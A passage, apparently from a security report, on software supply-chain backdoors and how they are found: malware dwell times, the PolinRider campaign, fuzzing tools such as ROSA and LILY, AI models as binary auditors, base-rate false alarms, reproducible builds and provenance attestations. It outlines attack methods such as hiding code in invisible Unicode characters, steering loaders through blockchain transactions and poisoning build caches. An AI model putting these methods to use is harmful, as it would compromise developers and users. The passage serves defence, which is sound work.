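These figures describe mostly crude malware. Of the 174 packages, 61% imitated the names of other packages, and only 5% opened a backdoor through which an attacker could send commands. The sample is also incomplete, because Ohm and colleagues could obtain the code of only 174 of the 469 malicious packages they knew of. Registries usually delete malware, so the researchers had to search mirrors and archives. A mirror is more likely to have copied a package that stayed online for months than one that disappeared within hours,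 so the average times online are probably too high for the full set of 469.

The newest measurement, in *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), found much shorter lifetimes. The paper reconstructed 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and the longest with a known removal time stayed online for 2.5 days.

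The two studies are not directly comparable, so they do not show that discovery has become hundreds of times faster. Santos-Grueiro studied hijacked packages, many of them very popular, while most packages in the earlier sample were imitations that relied on users choosing them by mistake. Malware that reaches thousands of machines in its first hour has many more chances to be noticed. The studies also measured different intervals, one ending at the public advisory and the other at removal.

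Registries do seem to have become faster at removing malware, though. Socket reported that Mike Fiedler, a security engineer at PyPI, had seen malware that used to stay up for months disappear within hours, and often within minutes. PyPI (2025) processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025 and dealt with 66% of them within four hours and 92% within a day. Those times are measured from when somebody sends a report. In the attack on telnyx, the first report came after 1 hour 45 minutes, according to PyPI. A package that nobody suspects can stay up for years. *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious packages, cites one that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, and users downloaded it 37,100 times.

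Because most of these attacks were short-lived, a simple defence is a dependency cooldown, in which the installation tool refuses any version less than, say, a week old. Santos-Grueiro calculated that a strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases, and a seven-day wait 40. William Woodruff, who proposed cooldowns in November 2025, found that eight of ten attacks had lasted less than a week, according to *Package managers need to cool down* (2026).

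A cooldown helps only if someone else finds the problem during the wait. It would have delayed the xz backdoor by a week and made almost no difference to the four long-lived cases. It can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner that identifies updates the user shouldn't wait for.

### PolinRider and the speed of automated attacks

Automation has also made attackers faster. Jia Tan needed more than two years to get a backdoor into one project. PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, hit 2,040 GitHub repositories between 27 October and 6 November 2026, or about 185 a day. By late November, it had reached at least 7,609 repositories belonging to 2,330 accounts, mostly those of individual developers, according to figures from the security company Apiiro in ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers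 It* (2026).

The campaign spreads through developers' own computers. The Hacker News (2026) describes fake recruiters who send programmers a test assignment containing malware. Once running, the malware uses the victim's GitHub access to rewrite the victim's earlier changes, adding malicious code but keeping the original author, message and date. It then replaces the public history with the altered one using a force-push, which overwrites the copy on the server.

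Anyone who reads the history afterwards sees an old change by a familiar person. The Webmin attacker had used a similar trick, backdating a timestamp. A force-push does leave a clue, because another developer's existing copy of the project no longer matches the one on GitHub. But a project with a single author may have no other copy that anyone compares with GitHub's.

The newest version of the malicious code is a Python loader, a small program that fetches and runs others. It looks up the latest transaction that a certain wallet on the Ethereum blockchain has sent to itself, decodes the attached data as JavaScript and runs it. The JavaScript reads a second wallet to find the attackers' server. If defenders shut that server down, the attackers can direct every loader to a new server with a single transaction.

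PolinRider can spread from one machine in minutes, but the campaign may have been active for about 21 months before SafeDep reported finding this loader in 375 repositories. SafeDep published its report in November 2026, and there is evidence that the campaign began as early as February 2025. The totals count only the repositories that researchers have identified, and they don't show how long each one was infected.

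PolinRider also uses a different route from the hijacked packages that Santos-Grueiro measured. There is no evidence that the attackers distributed this loader through PyPI or npm, where the registry could quarantine a package for everyone. Instead, the owners of thousands of repositories each have to clean up their own.

### Backdoors that nobody has found

Every backdoor described so far is known because somebody found it, which creates a selection effect. The known cases differ from the rest because something gave them away, so their number doesn't show how many others remain.

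Searches have shown that a large share of malicious packages can go unreported. *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* describes a search of PyPI, npm and RubyGems that found 339 malicious packages nobody had reported, compared with 312 that the community had reported. The registries confirmed and removed 278 of the new ones, and three of those had more than 100,000 downloads each.

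*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (2020) reports that most of the newly found malicious packages, 291, were on RubyGems. Yet Ohm and colleagues, working at about the same time, found that RubyGems tended to catch malicious packages sooner than the other two registries. A registry can remove known malware quickly and still host a lot of undetected malware.

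Later searches have had similar results. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested a new detector on PyPI and reported 219 malicious packages, all of which PyPI's maintainers confirmed. Users had downloaded them 39,420 times in three months. It also found more than 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI's mirrors, so deleting a package from the main registry doesn't always remove it from circulation.

These searches provide less evidence about carefully hidden backdoors. Of the 219 packages, 94.4% ran their malicious code as soon as someone installed them, and most imitated the name of a legitimate package. Detectors built from known malware are best at finding similar malware. They might well miss a fixed account like the one in InterBase, which contacted no outside server and stole nothing by itself.

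Recent statistics are also biased towards short dwell times. A 2026 study can include only those 2025 attacks that people discovered within about a year. The Magento backdoor, planted in 2019 and found in 2025, would have been missing from every study of 2019 attacks published before 2025.

Nobody can calculate from these cases how often a slowdown leads to a backdoor's discovery. Cases with visible side effects, such as xz, are easy to collect because they make good stories. The four long-lived backdoors are biased the other way. A backdoor that noticeably slows a program is less likely to survive for years, so we would expect few discoveries through slowdowns among the oldest cases, even if they were common overall.

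## Searching for hidden code: human review, measurement and AI auditors

A programmer found the InterBase password by reading source code. Freund started investigating only after he noticed that a program was slow. Developers can also search for hidden code before anything seems wrong, by reading a program, by running it and watching what it does, or by having an AI model do either.

### Many readers

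In his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, the programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". He called this Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. People often quote it to argue that open source can be trusted because, if thousands of people can read the code, somebody will spot what is wrong with it.

In his longer version, Raymond claims more narrowly that with enough testers and fellow developers, somebody will quickly work out the cause of almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone. This is about problems that people have already noticed. It fits the xz case rather well, because strangers analyzed the backdoor within days of Freund's announcement, but it gives much less reason to expect anybody to find a backdoor that causes no trouble.

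Defenders of open development often cite a 2003 attempt to plant a backdoor in the Linux kernel. The kernel's developers kept the main copy of the source in a system called BitKeeper. BitMover, the company that made BitKeeper, also provided a copy in an older system, CVS, for developers who preferred it. On 5 November, Larry McVoy, who ran BitMover, told the kernel mailing list that an automatic check had flagged a file in the CVS copy. Somebody had apparently broken into the server and edited the file directly, so it no longer matched the original.

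The intruder had added two lines to wait4, a function that programs call to wait for other programs to finish. The lines looked like a routine check that rejected an odd combination of options if the caller was the administrator, whose user number is 0. In the language C, two equals signs compare values and a single one assigns a value. The intruder had written only one, so the code set the caller's user number to 0 instead of checking it. Any program that called wait4 with that combination of options would have gained the administrator's rights.

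Readers on the mailing list soon understood what the lines did, but they saw them because a program had compared two copies of the code, not because anyone had been reviewing wait4. The case shows that experts can recognise a backdoor when someone points them to the right two lines, but not that they would have found those lines among the millions of others in the kernel.

### Code that people can't see or don't read

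The xz attacker hid the backdoor in test files that looked like meaningless bytes. The attackers behind GlassWorm hid code in ordinary text. The company Koi Security found GlassWorm in extensions for the code editor Visual Studio Code and reported it in October 2025.

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes 256 variation selectors, which are invisible characters that change how the character before them looks. A byte also has 256 possible values, so an attacker can encode any program as a string of variation selectors, using one selector for each byte. Most editors show the string as empty space. A short piece of visible code then decodes the string and runs the program.

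A reviewer scrolling through such a file would have seen a gap and a few unremarkable lines. Koi's researchers opened the code only after automated checks had flagged a change in one extension's behaviour. But source code has almost no legitimate use for long runs of these characters, so a simple automated search before each merge would stop this trick.

Most of the time, though, there is simply too much code to read. In *Not In My Git Yard*, Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) compared versions of 13 open-source programs included in successive Debian and Ubuntu releases. Two versions of the programming language PHP differed by 2.1 million lines on average. At 400 lines an hour, which is fast for a careful review, one person would need about three years of full-time work to read that many lines, and PHP is only one of the many programs in a distribution.

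The amount of new code is also growing quickly. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites GitHub figures showing that monthly commits on the site rose from 1.4 billion to 2.9 billion between April and August 2026. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports a warning that AI coding tools are creating more review work for maintainers, many of whose projects have no reliable funding. The amount of code per potential reader is probably rising, even though there may be more potential readers than ever.

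### Performance baselines

A project can time each version of a program on a fixed job and compare the result with those of earlier versions. This test would have immediately caught the half-second delay that Freund noticed. It could miss a smaller delay if the timings normally vary by that much.

Suppose login times for the same version have a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds (an assumed figure, not one Freund measured). The difference between the times of two single logins then has a standard deviation of about 0.07 seconds. A delay of 0.5 seconds is about seven times as large, so one login with each version is enough to reveal it.

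For a smaller delay, the tester has to average many runs. The number of runs for each version is

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ / δ)²

where σ is the spread between runs and δ is the delay that the tester wants to detect. The value z₁ depends on how many false alarms the tester will accept. It is 1.960 for a two-sided test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when the versions are equally fast. The value z₂ depends on how many real delays the test should catch. It is 0.842 for 80%, which statisticians call a power of 80%. For a delay of 0.005 seconds this gives

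n = 2 × (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.05 / 0.005)² ≈ 1,570

runs per version.

At 0.3 seconds per login, 1,570 runs take under eight minutes. But Freund thought that a less disguised backdoor might have needed only a few hundred microseconds. To detect a delay of 300 microseconds, the tester would need about 436,000 runs per version, which would take a day and a half. Reducing the variation between runs helps more than adding runs, because cutting the spread to a tenth cuts the number of runs needed to a hundredth. Testers can often do this by counting the processor's instructions instead of measuring time.

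Deciding what a slowdown means is harder. New versions are often slightly slower because they do more. If a distribution tested 1,000 programs whose speed had not changed, a test at the 5% significance level would still produce about 50 false alarms. Testers also have to start the program the way its users do. The xz backdoor didn't run when sshd was started from a terminal, so timing it there would have given a normal result. Comparing a program with a baseline also can't reveal a backdoor that was already present when the baseline was recorded, as with the InterBase password.

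### Sandboxes and network monitoring

Testers can also install a package in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't do damage, and record what it does. The OpenSSF's Package Analysis project does this with packages from registries such as PyPI and npm, logging the files they open, the commands they run and the internet addresses they contact. The OpenSSF reported in April 2022 that the project had found more than 200 malicious packages in about a month. This approach suits crude malware because it usually runs as soon as someone installs it.

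Monitoring can continue after installation. In March 2025 attackers altered tj-actions/changed-files, an add-on for GitHub's automated workflows that more than 23,000 repositories used. The security company StepSecurity noticed the attack because its monitoring tool recorded workflows contacting an unexpected address. The same kind of monitoring could have exposed the BoltDB imitation.

Neither method would have worked on xz, because the backdoor made no outgoing connections and acted only when someone connected with the right key.

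### Fuzzing for backdoors

A test cannot expose a backdoor activated by a trigger unless the test supplies that trigger. Without it, the program runs the same code as a clean version, apart from the check for the trigger, so even a thousand passed tests do not rule out a backdoor.

Fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, have a better chance of finding the trigger. An eight-byte secret has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at 1,000 guesses a second would take more than 500 million years. But modern fuzzers can make the program compare the secret one byte at a time. Each correct byte then takes the program slightly further, which the fuzzer detects, and it keeps that input to build on. This way it needs at most 8 × 256, or 2,048, guesses.

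The fuzzer must also detect when it has triggered a backdoor. Fuzzers normally look for crashes, and a well-made backdoor doesn't cause one. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) solves this by watching system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or start another program. A backdoor has to make such requests to do anything outside the program that is useful to an attacker.

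Their example is a hidden password in sudo, a tool that runs commands with another user's rights. Wrong passwords should all have much the same effect, namely an error message. If one wrong password makes sudo start a command instead, the system calls are different. ROSA, their tool, looks for such differences in two stages:

1. It fuzzes the program briefly, for one minute in the main tests, and saves inputs that exercise different parts of the code. These serve as examples of normal behaviour.
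2. It then fuzzes the program for hours. For each new input, it finds the saved input that took the most similar path through the code. If the two inputs lead to different types of system call, ROSA reports the new one as suspicious.

A person then has to check the reports, because some of the differences are harmless.

The test set contained 17 backdoors. Seven were real, including the D-Link router backdoor with the backwards string, and researchers had written the other ten for testing. Kokkonis and colleagues ran ROSA ten times on each program, for eight hours each time, plus ten more times on a Belkin router with better starting inputs. ROSA found the backdoor in 156 of the 180 runs, after an hour and a half on average. An expert had to check about seven inputs per run, at roughly two minutes each. Stringer, an older tool that searches programs for suspicious pieces of text, found only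 four of the 17 and produced about 308 pieces of text to check.

ROSA recognised the result whenever the fuzzer produced the trigger, but in all 24 failed runs the fuzzer never did. Success can depend heavily on the fuzzer's starting inputs. ROSA missed the Belkin backdoor in all ten runs with standard inputs, but found it in seven of ten when the inputs concentrated on web addresses.

Kokkonis and colleagues left the xz backdoor out of the test set because its trigger needs a signature made with the attacker's private key. A nearly correct signature fails just like a completely wrong one, so the fuzzer can't work towards the correct one byte by byte. ROSA's good results therefore apply to backdoors with simpler triggers. Those are common enough, since all seven real backdoors in the test set were of this kind.

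Eight hours and a handful of false alarms are acceptable for an occasional audit, but not for checking every change. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli therefore built LILY, which compares a new version with the previous one and runs for ten minutes. It raises an alarm only if an input causes behaviour that is unusual for the new version and that the old version doesn't show. LILY raised false alarms in 0.2% of the runs on harmless commits, compared with at least 10% when it required only one of these conditions.

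LILY raised an alarm in 90% of runs on 13 commits with planted backdoors. Whole releases contain many more changes, and LILY raised an alarm in 83% of runs on those with backdoors and 4.3% of runs on clean ones. Of the 43 false alarms, 40 concerned a single sound library. LILY also shows which new lines caused the behaviour, usually a dozen or fewer out of thousands or millions.

Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that LILY would probably have stopped three real attacks, on PHP and on the file-transfer servers vsFTPd and ProFTPD. The claim is strongest for vsFTPd, where a user name containing a smiley opened the server to the attacker, because LILY caught that backdoor every time. It caught the ProFTPD backdoor in only 34 of 80 release runs, mainly because old releases had poor fuzzing set-ups, so a distribution would have had to repeat the test to rely on it. In a separate measurement on harmless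 commits, the fuzzer reached only about a third of the changed lines on average.

### AI models as auditors

An AI model can find a backdoor without triggering it, because it can read the code that checks for the trigger. It can also analyse compiled programs, which takes human experts a long time.

The software company Quesma tested this with a benchmark called BinaryAudit. Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, added backdoors to open-source programs such as the web server lighttpd and the network server dnsmasq. They gave AI models the compiled programs, without the source code, and standard analysis tools such as Ghidra. In most tasks, the model had to locate the function containing the backdoor. The backdoors were not well disguised, and Grabowski and colleagues say a skilled human analyst could have found them fairly easily.

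Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in February 2026, solved 49% of the tasks. On clean programs, the models reported non-existent backdoors or other problems 28% of the time.

The models missed real backdoors and also reported ones that did not exist. The backdoor in dnsmasq ran any command that arrived in a certain kind of network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and identified that it ran commands, but attributed this to dnsmasq's normal ability to run scripts and never checked where the commands came from. Gemini 3 Pro described in technical detail a backdoor in the way one server read its settings, although the source code contained nothing of the kind.

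A later table in Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* covers 26 models, and the top score is still 49%. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that score but raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest effort setting, scored 46% with no false alarms. Its true false-alarm rate could still be well above zero, because the benchmark has only 33 tasks and only some of them use clean programs. Even a model that passed 33 clean programs in a row could have a true false-alarm rate of almost 9%, at the 95% confidence level.

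The 49% record dates from February 2026, so it probably understates what the newest models can do. More recent tests have used source code. *PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) found that six AI review systems caught between 42% and 79% of 208 planted attacks when given each attack whole, but it reported no false-alarm rate.

An AI reviewer can reject a vulnerable change for the wrong reason. Chen and colleagues collected 12 proposed changes from real projects that contained previously undisclosed vulnerabilities. Their own AI reviewer, PRGuard, and a commercial one, CodeRabbit, each rejected 10 of the 12. PRGuard identified the flaw and gave evidence for it in all 10 cases, but CodeRabbit did so in only four. In the other six, a developer could have fixed what CodeRabbit reported and left the real flaw in place.

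The comparison favours PRGuard, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because PRGuard had itself discovered those 12 flaws. On a wider set of 31 changes, it identified 1.38 times as many flaws as CodeRabbit. These tests also involved vulnerabilities rather than backdoors. But the problem would be at least as serious with a backdoor, because a maintainer who thinks a rejected change contains an innocent mistake will probably invite the attacker to fix it and resubmit.

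AI companies' reports of their own successes are also hard to judge without false-alarm rates. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* discusses Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported that outside contractors largely agreed with the model's severity ratings for its findings. But outsiders can't tell whether those findings were typical without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

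### False alarms when backdoors are rare

Tests of detectors usually contain a much higher share of malicious code than real software collections do. In the main data set of *CASHEWS* (2026), a study of AI detectors for npm packages, half of the 4,884 files are malicious. AWS uses a similar split in its test of how well AI models find vulnerabilities. An even split makes models easier to compare, but it does not show how many of a detector's alarms would be false in ordinary use.

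If p is the share of programs with a backdoor, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p)).

Nobody knows p, the share of programs that have a backdoor, so the table assumes 1 in 10,000, or 10 in a set of 100,000. It applies results from the tests above to such a set. Those tests differ too much for the table to serve as a ranking.

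| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Backdoors found, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in BinaryAudit | 49% | 17% | 4.9 | About 17,000 | 0.03% |
| LILY on releases | 83% | 4.3% | 8.3 | About 4,300 | 0.2% |
| LILY on commits | 90% | 0.2% | 9 | About 200 | 4% |
| An imaginary detector with a very low false-alarm rate | 49% | 0.001% | 4.9 | About 1 | 83% |

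The last row uses the false-alarm rate that Grabowski and colleagues consider necessary for practical malware detection. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more here than raising the detection rate. If a model found every backdoor in BinaryAudit but still flagged 17% of clean programs, more than 99.9% of its alarms would be false.

Their demand may be too strict for some uses, because the time it takes to check a false alarm also matters. If checking one of LILY's reports takes two minutes, as with ROSA, one person could get through 200 alarms in a working day, which would be well worth it to find nine backdoors. At the same speed, 17,000 alarms would take 567 hours, and checking a claim about a compiled program usually takes much longer than two minutes. Volunteers also lose patience with false reports. The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped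 paying for bug reports partly because so many AI-generated ones were nonsense.

Malware is less rare in places where people send files they already distrust. On 18 October 2025, the scanning service VirusTotal (2025) received 9,981 Mac programs for the first time. Its AI tool flagged 164 of them, or 1.6%, while more than 70 antivirus engines together flagged 67. Older methods also raise false alarms, and manual review found 30 files that Microsoft's engine had wrongly flagged. If all 164 programs were malicious, a detector with Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would have found about 80 of them and raised about 1,700 false alarms that day.

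### Scoring projects and contributors

Since nobody can examine every program closely, some researchers try to predict where an attacker would strike. *An LLM-based Quantitative Framework for Evaluating High-Stealthy Backdoor Risks* (Yan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores 66 important Debian packages for backdoor risk. The score reflects how many other packages depend on a project and how easily a newcomer can gain control of it. It also covers binary files that reviewers can't read and the safety of automated workflows. An AI model helps judge, for example, whether the description of a change matches its content.

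The xz project received the highest possible risk rating both for the packages that depend on it and for binary test files. This is weak evidence that the score works, because Yan and colleagues designed part of it with the xz attack in mind and checked it against no other known attack. The ranking of the packages hardly changed when they varied the weights and replaced the AI model, which shows that the score is stable but not that it identifies the right projects.

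Many projects share the features that made xz an attractive target. Of the 66 packages, 23 were rated high-risk for their binary test files and 35 for how easily newcomers can gain power. Presumably almost all of them are harmless.

Other researchers look for suspicious people. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025) compared Jia Tan's contributions with Collin's. Jia Tan changed an average of 132 lines per file, compared with 47 for Collin, and made the largest changes around the time the backdoor was added. Jia Tan also committed code at unusual hours during that period, though some earlier harmless commits had come at unusual hours too.

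These differences are easy to find when the attacker is already known. An honest contributor who adds translations or test data may also change many lines at once. Welsh and colleagues present the work as a proposal and don't say how unusual a contributor's behaviour would have to be before a project should worry.

One method was tested more broadly, before anyone knew about the xz backdoor. In 2023 Ganz and colleagues published a machine-learning model that looks for unusual behaviour in a project's history. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, it detected 15 of 19 attacks, including the one on PHP, with an average false-alarm rate of 10.75%. Many of the other attacks were less relevant to backdoors, since they included student projects infected with the same worm and attacks that only destroyed things. If 1 in 10,000 cases were malicious, such a model would raise more than 1,300 false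 alarms for every attack it found, and each false alarm would cast suspicion on a real person.

A wrong score for a project does less harm, because the score can be used only to choose which programs get a closer look. One eight-hour ROSA run on each of the 23 packages with risky test files would take 184 hours of computing, which a distribution could easily provide. These runs would probably find any backdoor with a simple password, but not one like Jia Tan's.

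## Checking that the shipped program matches its source

Webmin's public repository never contained its backdoor, and the xz repository lacked the line that activated its backdoor. In both cases, somebody could have noticed the tampering by comparing what users downloaded with the public source code, even without knowing what a backdoor looks like. Developers can make such comparisons at several points between the repository and the finished program, but each comparison can reveal only tampering in the steps between the two things compared.

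### Release archives and the repository

The simplest check compares a release tarball with the repository at the commit that the maintainer marked as the release. The checker unpacks the tarball and lists every file that differs or exists on only one side. An empty list proves that the tarball matches the public source, but not that the source is harmless.

Two archives generated from the same repository can have different hashes, so comparing hashes is not enough. Adrian Bunk, a Debian developer, raised this problem with kpcyrd (2024) in the April 2024 discussion *New supply-chain security tool*, and concluded that a proper tool would have to compare the archives' contents.

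In older C projects, the release tarball usually differs from the repository. Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*, an audit by another Debian developer, shows the differences for xz 5.8.1, released in 2025. Its tarball has more than 80,000 lines that are not in the repository, including 26,434 in a single generated script, configure, and 274 in a legitimate copy of build-to-host.m4, the file in which Jia Tan hid the trigger.

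The same comparison for version 5.6.0 would have listed the malicious script, but a packager would probably have passed over it. According to the audit, even a diligent packager could not reasonably have spotted it. The one small clue was the file's inflated version number. The problem is much easier to see next to a clean copy of the same file. *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* (Malka, 2025) includes that comparison, in which the attacker's 27 added lines stand out.

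Some people proposed that distributions discard the generated files and regenerate them. Bunk (2024) pointed out in *New supply-chain security tool* that Debian's build of xz had already done this. It didn't help, because build-to-host.m4 is one of the files the tools use to generate configure.

A better solution is to make tarballs reproducible, as the database project PostgreSQL has done. Anyone can then start from the repository, repeat the steps and get the same archive, including the generated files. If xz had worked this way, the altered script would have been an unexplained difference instead of one extra file among dozens. But only the upstream project can make this change, so Malka expects adoption to be slow.

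Distributions could also stop using maintainers' tarballs. Lins and colleagues looked at about 61 Debian packages that popular server programs depend on. Only 10 used the archive that the hosting site generates from the repository. For nine others, they could not work out exactly where the code came from.

Debian now has a service, Debaudit, that checks whether its source packages match the upstream release and the packagers' repository. Reproducible Builds (2026) described it in March. According to a January message in the Debian discussion *Include git commit id and git tree id* (2026), about 8% of upstream tarballs in Debian unstable could not be proven identical to the originals. Debaudit had matched about 75% of source packages to a repository, and about 7,000 remained untraced.

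Most of these mismatches are probably innocent. Packagers sometimes have to remove files for copyright reasons, and some have made an "upstream" archive by hand because it was easier. The developer who audited xz knew of no malicious case, but noted that it is hard to prove whether a mismatch is a mistake or malicious. If packagers recorded which commit they meant to upload, a false record would at least be evidence of intent.

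To check a PyPI package against its source, an auditor first has to find the commit it was built from. Maintainers usually mark that commit with a tag, but tags can be missing or wrong. *VCAligner*, a paper summarised in the July report of Reproducible Builds (2026), instead indexes file contents across a project's history and looks for the commit that matches the release. In a test on 2,984 popular packages, tags seemed to work for 85%. For the rest, auditors would have had to search 10.3 million commits, and VCAligner reduced this to under 65,000.

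Even if a package's source files match the published source, Python may run other code. About 12,500 PyPI packages include cache files, which are compiled copies of the source that Python can run instead. *From Constrictor to Serpent*, another paper covered by Reproducible Builds, showed that an attacker can put malicious code into a cache file without changing the source. The paper found no malware that does this.

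### Rebuilding the program

A reproducible build checks the next step, from source archive to finished program. The person checking takes the source and a record of the build environment, such as the versions of the compiler and libraries. They build the program on their own machine and compare the result with the published file, byte by byte. If the two are identical, the published program came from that source and environment, and nobody tampered with it on the original build machine. (An attacker who had compromised both machines in the same way could still produce a match.)

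Reproducing the build from source would have caught the SolarWinds attack, if outsiders had had the source. It would not have caught the xz backdoor. Debian built xz from Jia Tan's tarball, and anyone reproducing that build would have started from the same tarball. The hidden script's checks would have passed again, and it would have added the same machine code, producing the same backdoored library. Lins and colleagues note that reproducibility does not help if the build starts from a compromised tarball.

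*Attestable Build Chain*, by Muto and Suzaki, makes the same objection to rebuilding in general and proposes recording which files a build opens (summarised in the June 2026 report of Reproducible Builds). Such a record might have helped with xz, because it would have shown the build unpacking a test file, which compiling liblzma does not require, but somebody would still have had to look at the record and find this strange.

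Debian has gone furthest in making reproducibility a requirement. On 9 May 2026, its release team began blocking new packages from the "testing" branch if an independent rebuild did not match. It also blocks updates to packages that are no longer reproducible. Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". In a reply to that message, Gevers (2026) allowed exceptions that maintainers must request and justify.

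Some people consider the rule's test easy because it only tries to recreate the original build conditions, which Debian records in a file for each build. Another of the project's services deliberately varies the conditions to expose hidden differences. Gevers defends using the original conditions for the rule because users need to know whether the programs they actually install can be reproduced.

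Rates elsewhere vary widely, partly because the studies measure different things.

| Collection | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Debian's next release, "forky", May 2026 | Over 98% | Packages that rebuilders reproduced, on every processor type |
| Nix packages, 2024 | Up to 93% | Packages with identical rebuilds |
| F-Droid, a store for Android apps | About 78% | Old app versions, all reproducible when published, that still give an identical file |
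| IzzyOnDroid, another Android store, June 2026 | 66.7% | Apps with reproducible builds |
| Popular PyPI releases, 2026 | 15.4% or 19.1%, depending on the tool | Rebuilds identical to the published package |

The Debian figure comes from Borisov's *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing*, which counted 23,728 successful packages. The figures for Nix, IzzyOnDroid, F-Droid and PyPI come from Reproducible Builds. Fedora had set a target of 99% but postponed it until Fedora 44, according to Reproducible Builds (2025).

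Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of F-Droid apps, and 83% of the builds succeeded. Of those, 94% were identical to the originals. Most failures happened because a dependency was no longer available, so a program that people can verify today may be impossible to verify in a few years.

A high rate of reproducible packages protects users only if somebody acts when a rebuilt package doesn't match the shipped one. A demonstration tool called repro-threshold makes Debian's installer check each package with two independent rebuilders and reject any they have not confirmed. The package's dependencies must also pass, so one unreproducible library can block many programs.

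### Building xz from both sources

Malka, a developer of the NixOS distribution, proposes combining the two comparisons. The distribution builds a program once from the maintainer's tarball and once from the repository, then compares the finished files. Harmless extras in the tarball, such as documentation or a ready-made configure script, should not affect the program. If the finished files differ, the distribution knows, without anyone reading 80,000 lines of generated code, that something in the tarball has changed the program.

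NixOS usually builds from repository archives, but it had used Jia Tan's tarball for xz because of a circular dependency. Building xz from the repository requires a tool called autoconf, and NixOS needs xz before it can build autoconf. The tarball avoids this problem because it already contains the files autoconf would have generated. Malka's second build takes place later, when autoconf is available.

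Malka first tried this on a clean version, and the copies of liblzma built from the tarball and the repository were identical. They were also identical for the backdoored version, 5.6.1. The backdoor had never been active on NixOS because the hidden script had found no sign of a Debian or RPM build. When Malka set RPM_ARCH, a variable the script checks for, the builds differed. The library from the tarball was 258 kilobytes, compared with 210 for the one from the repository, and it contained the function _get_cpuid, which Freund had also found.

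So NixOS would not have detected the backdoor with its normal settings, but Debian or Fedora would have, because their builds met the attacker's conditions for inserting it. The method works best when the distribution that ships a program also does the comparison, in the same environment where it builds its packages.

The method also needs programs whose builds are reproducible. Malka rebuilt the basic NixOS build tools from 17 dates between 2017 and 2023. xz was reproducible every time. On 12 of the dates, one or two other tools were not, usually the same ones. The compiler gcc, for instance, failed consistently until 2021. A distribution could therefore leave out the known failures and still treat a new mismatch as a serious warning.

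### Signatures and attestations

Anyone with a file, its signature and the signer's public key can calculate whether the holder of the matching private key signed exactly that file. The calculation does not show who holds the key, so the checker has to find that out another way, for example from the project's website.

The backdoored xz releases would have passed a signature check. In the mailing-list discussion *New supply-chain security tool*, one participant called upstream signatures overrated and thought that knowing what is in the code mattered more than knowing who sent it. Another replied that people could realistically verify only that code came from upstream, and that the backdoored xz packages had come from upstream.

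Signatures help against outsiders who replace a file on a server, unless those outsiders have also stolen the key. For stolen keys, Lins and colleagues suggest a transparency log, a public record that lists each release's hash and the version of the source it came from. A maintainer who finds an entry they did not make knows that someone else is using their key. This would have achieved little at xz, because Jia Tan would have been making the entries.

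A provenance attestation is a signed statement of which source and which build system produced a file. On npm, a typical one comes about like this:

1. GitHub runs the project's release workflow, which builds the package.
2. GitHub gives the workflow a token, a digital pass that identifies it and its repository.
3. The workflow presents the token to Sigstore, a public signing service, which confirms its identity and lets it sign.
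4. The signed statement names the repository, the workflow, the branch and the build machine, and npm publishes it with the package.

The user's software then compares the package's hash and origin with the statement. A match proves that that workflow produced this package. An attacker who has stolen only a password for uploading packages cannot produce such a statement, and neither can someone who registers a package with a similar name.

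Jia Tan packed the xz tarballs by hand, outside any public build system. If distributions had required an attestation, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered script, or some instruction for adding it, where people could inspect it. However, a missing attestation is suspicious only if the project normally provides one.

### Malicious packages with valid provenance

In 2026, attackers repeatedly got genuine attestations for malicious packages. On 11 May they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular collection of JavaScript tools. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. SLSA (2026), the project behind the specification that many of these attestations follow, published an analysis of what went wrong.

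The attackers copied the TanStack repository and proposed a change from their copy. One of the project's workflows ran code from such proposals with the project's privileges. The attackers' code used these privileges to alter a cache, a store of downloaded components that other workflows reuse. When the release workflow later loaded the cache, it also ran the attackers' code, which read the signing token from the machine's memory and published the packages.

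The attestations correctly named the repository, workflow and branch, so a user who checked for the expected build system would have found it. TanStack's source code was clean, so a rebuild on an independent machine would have given a different result. *How We Built a Sovereign, Reproducible Container Supply Chain for DevGuard*, another paper in the June report of Reproducible Builds, describes a security project that routinely builds its software on both GitHub and a German government platform, then compares the hashes.

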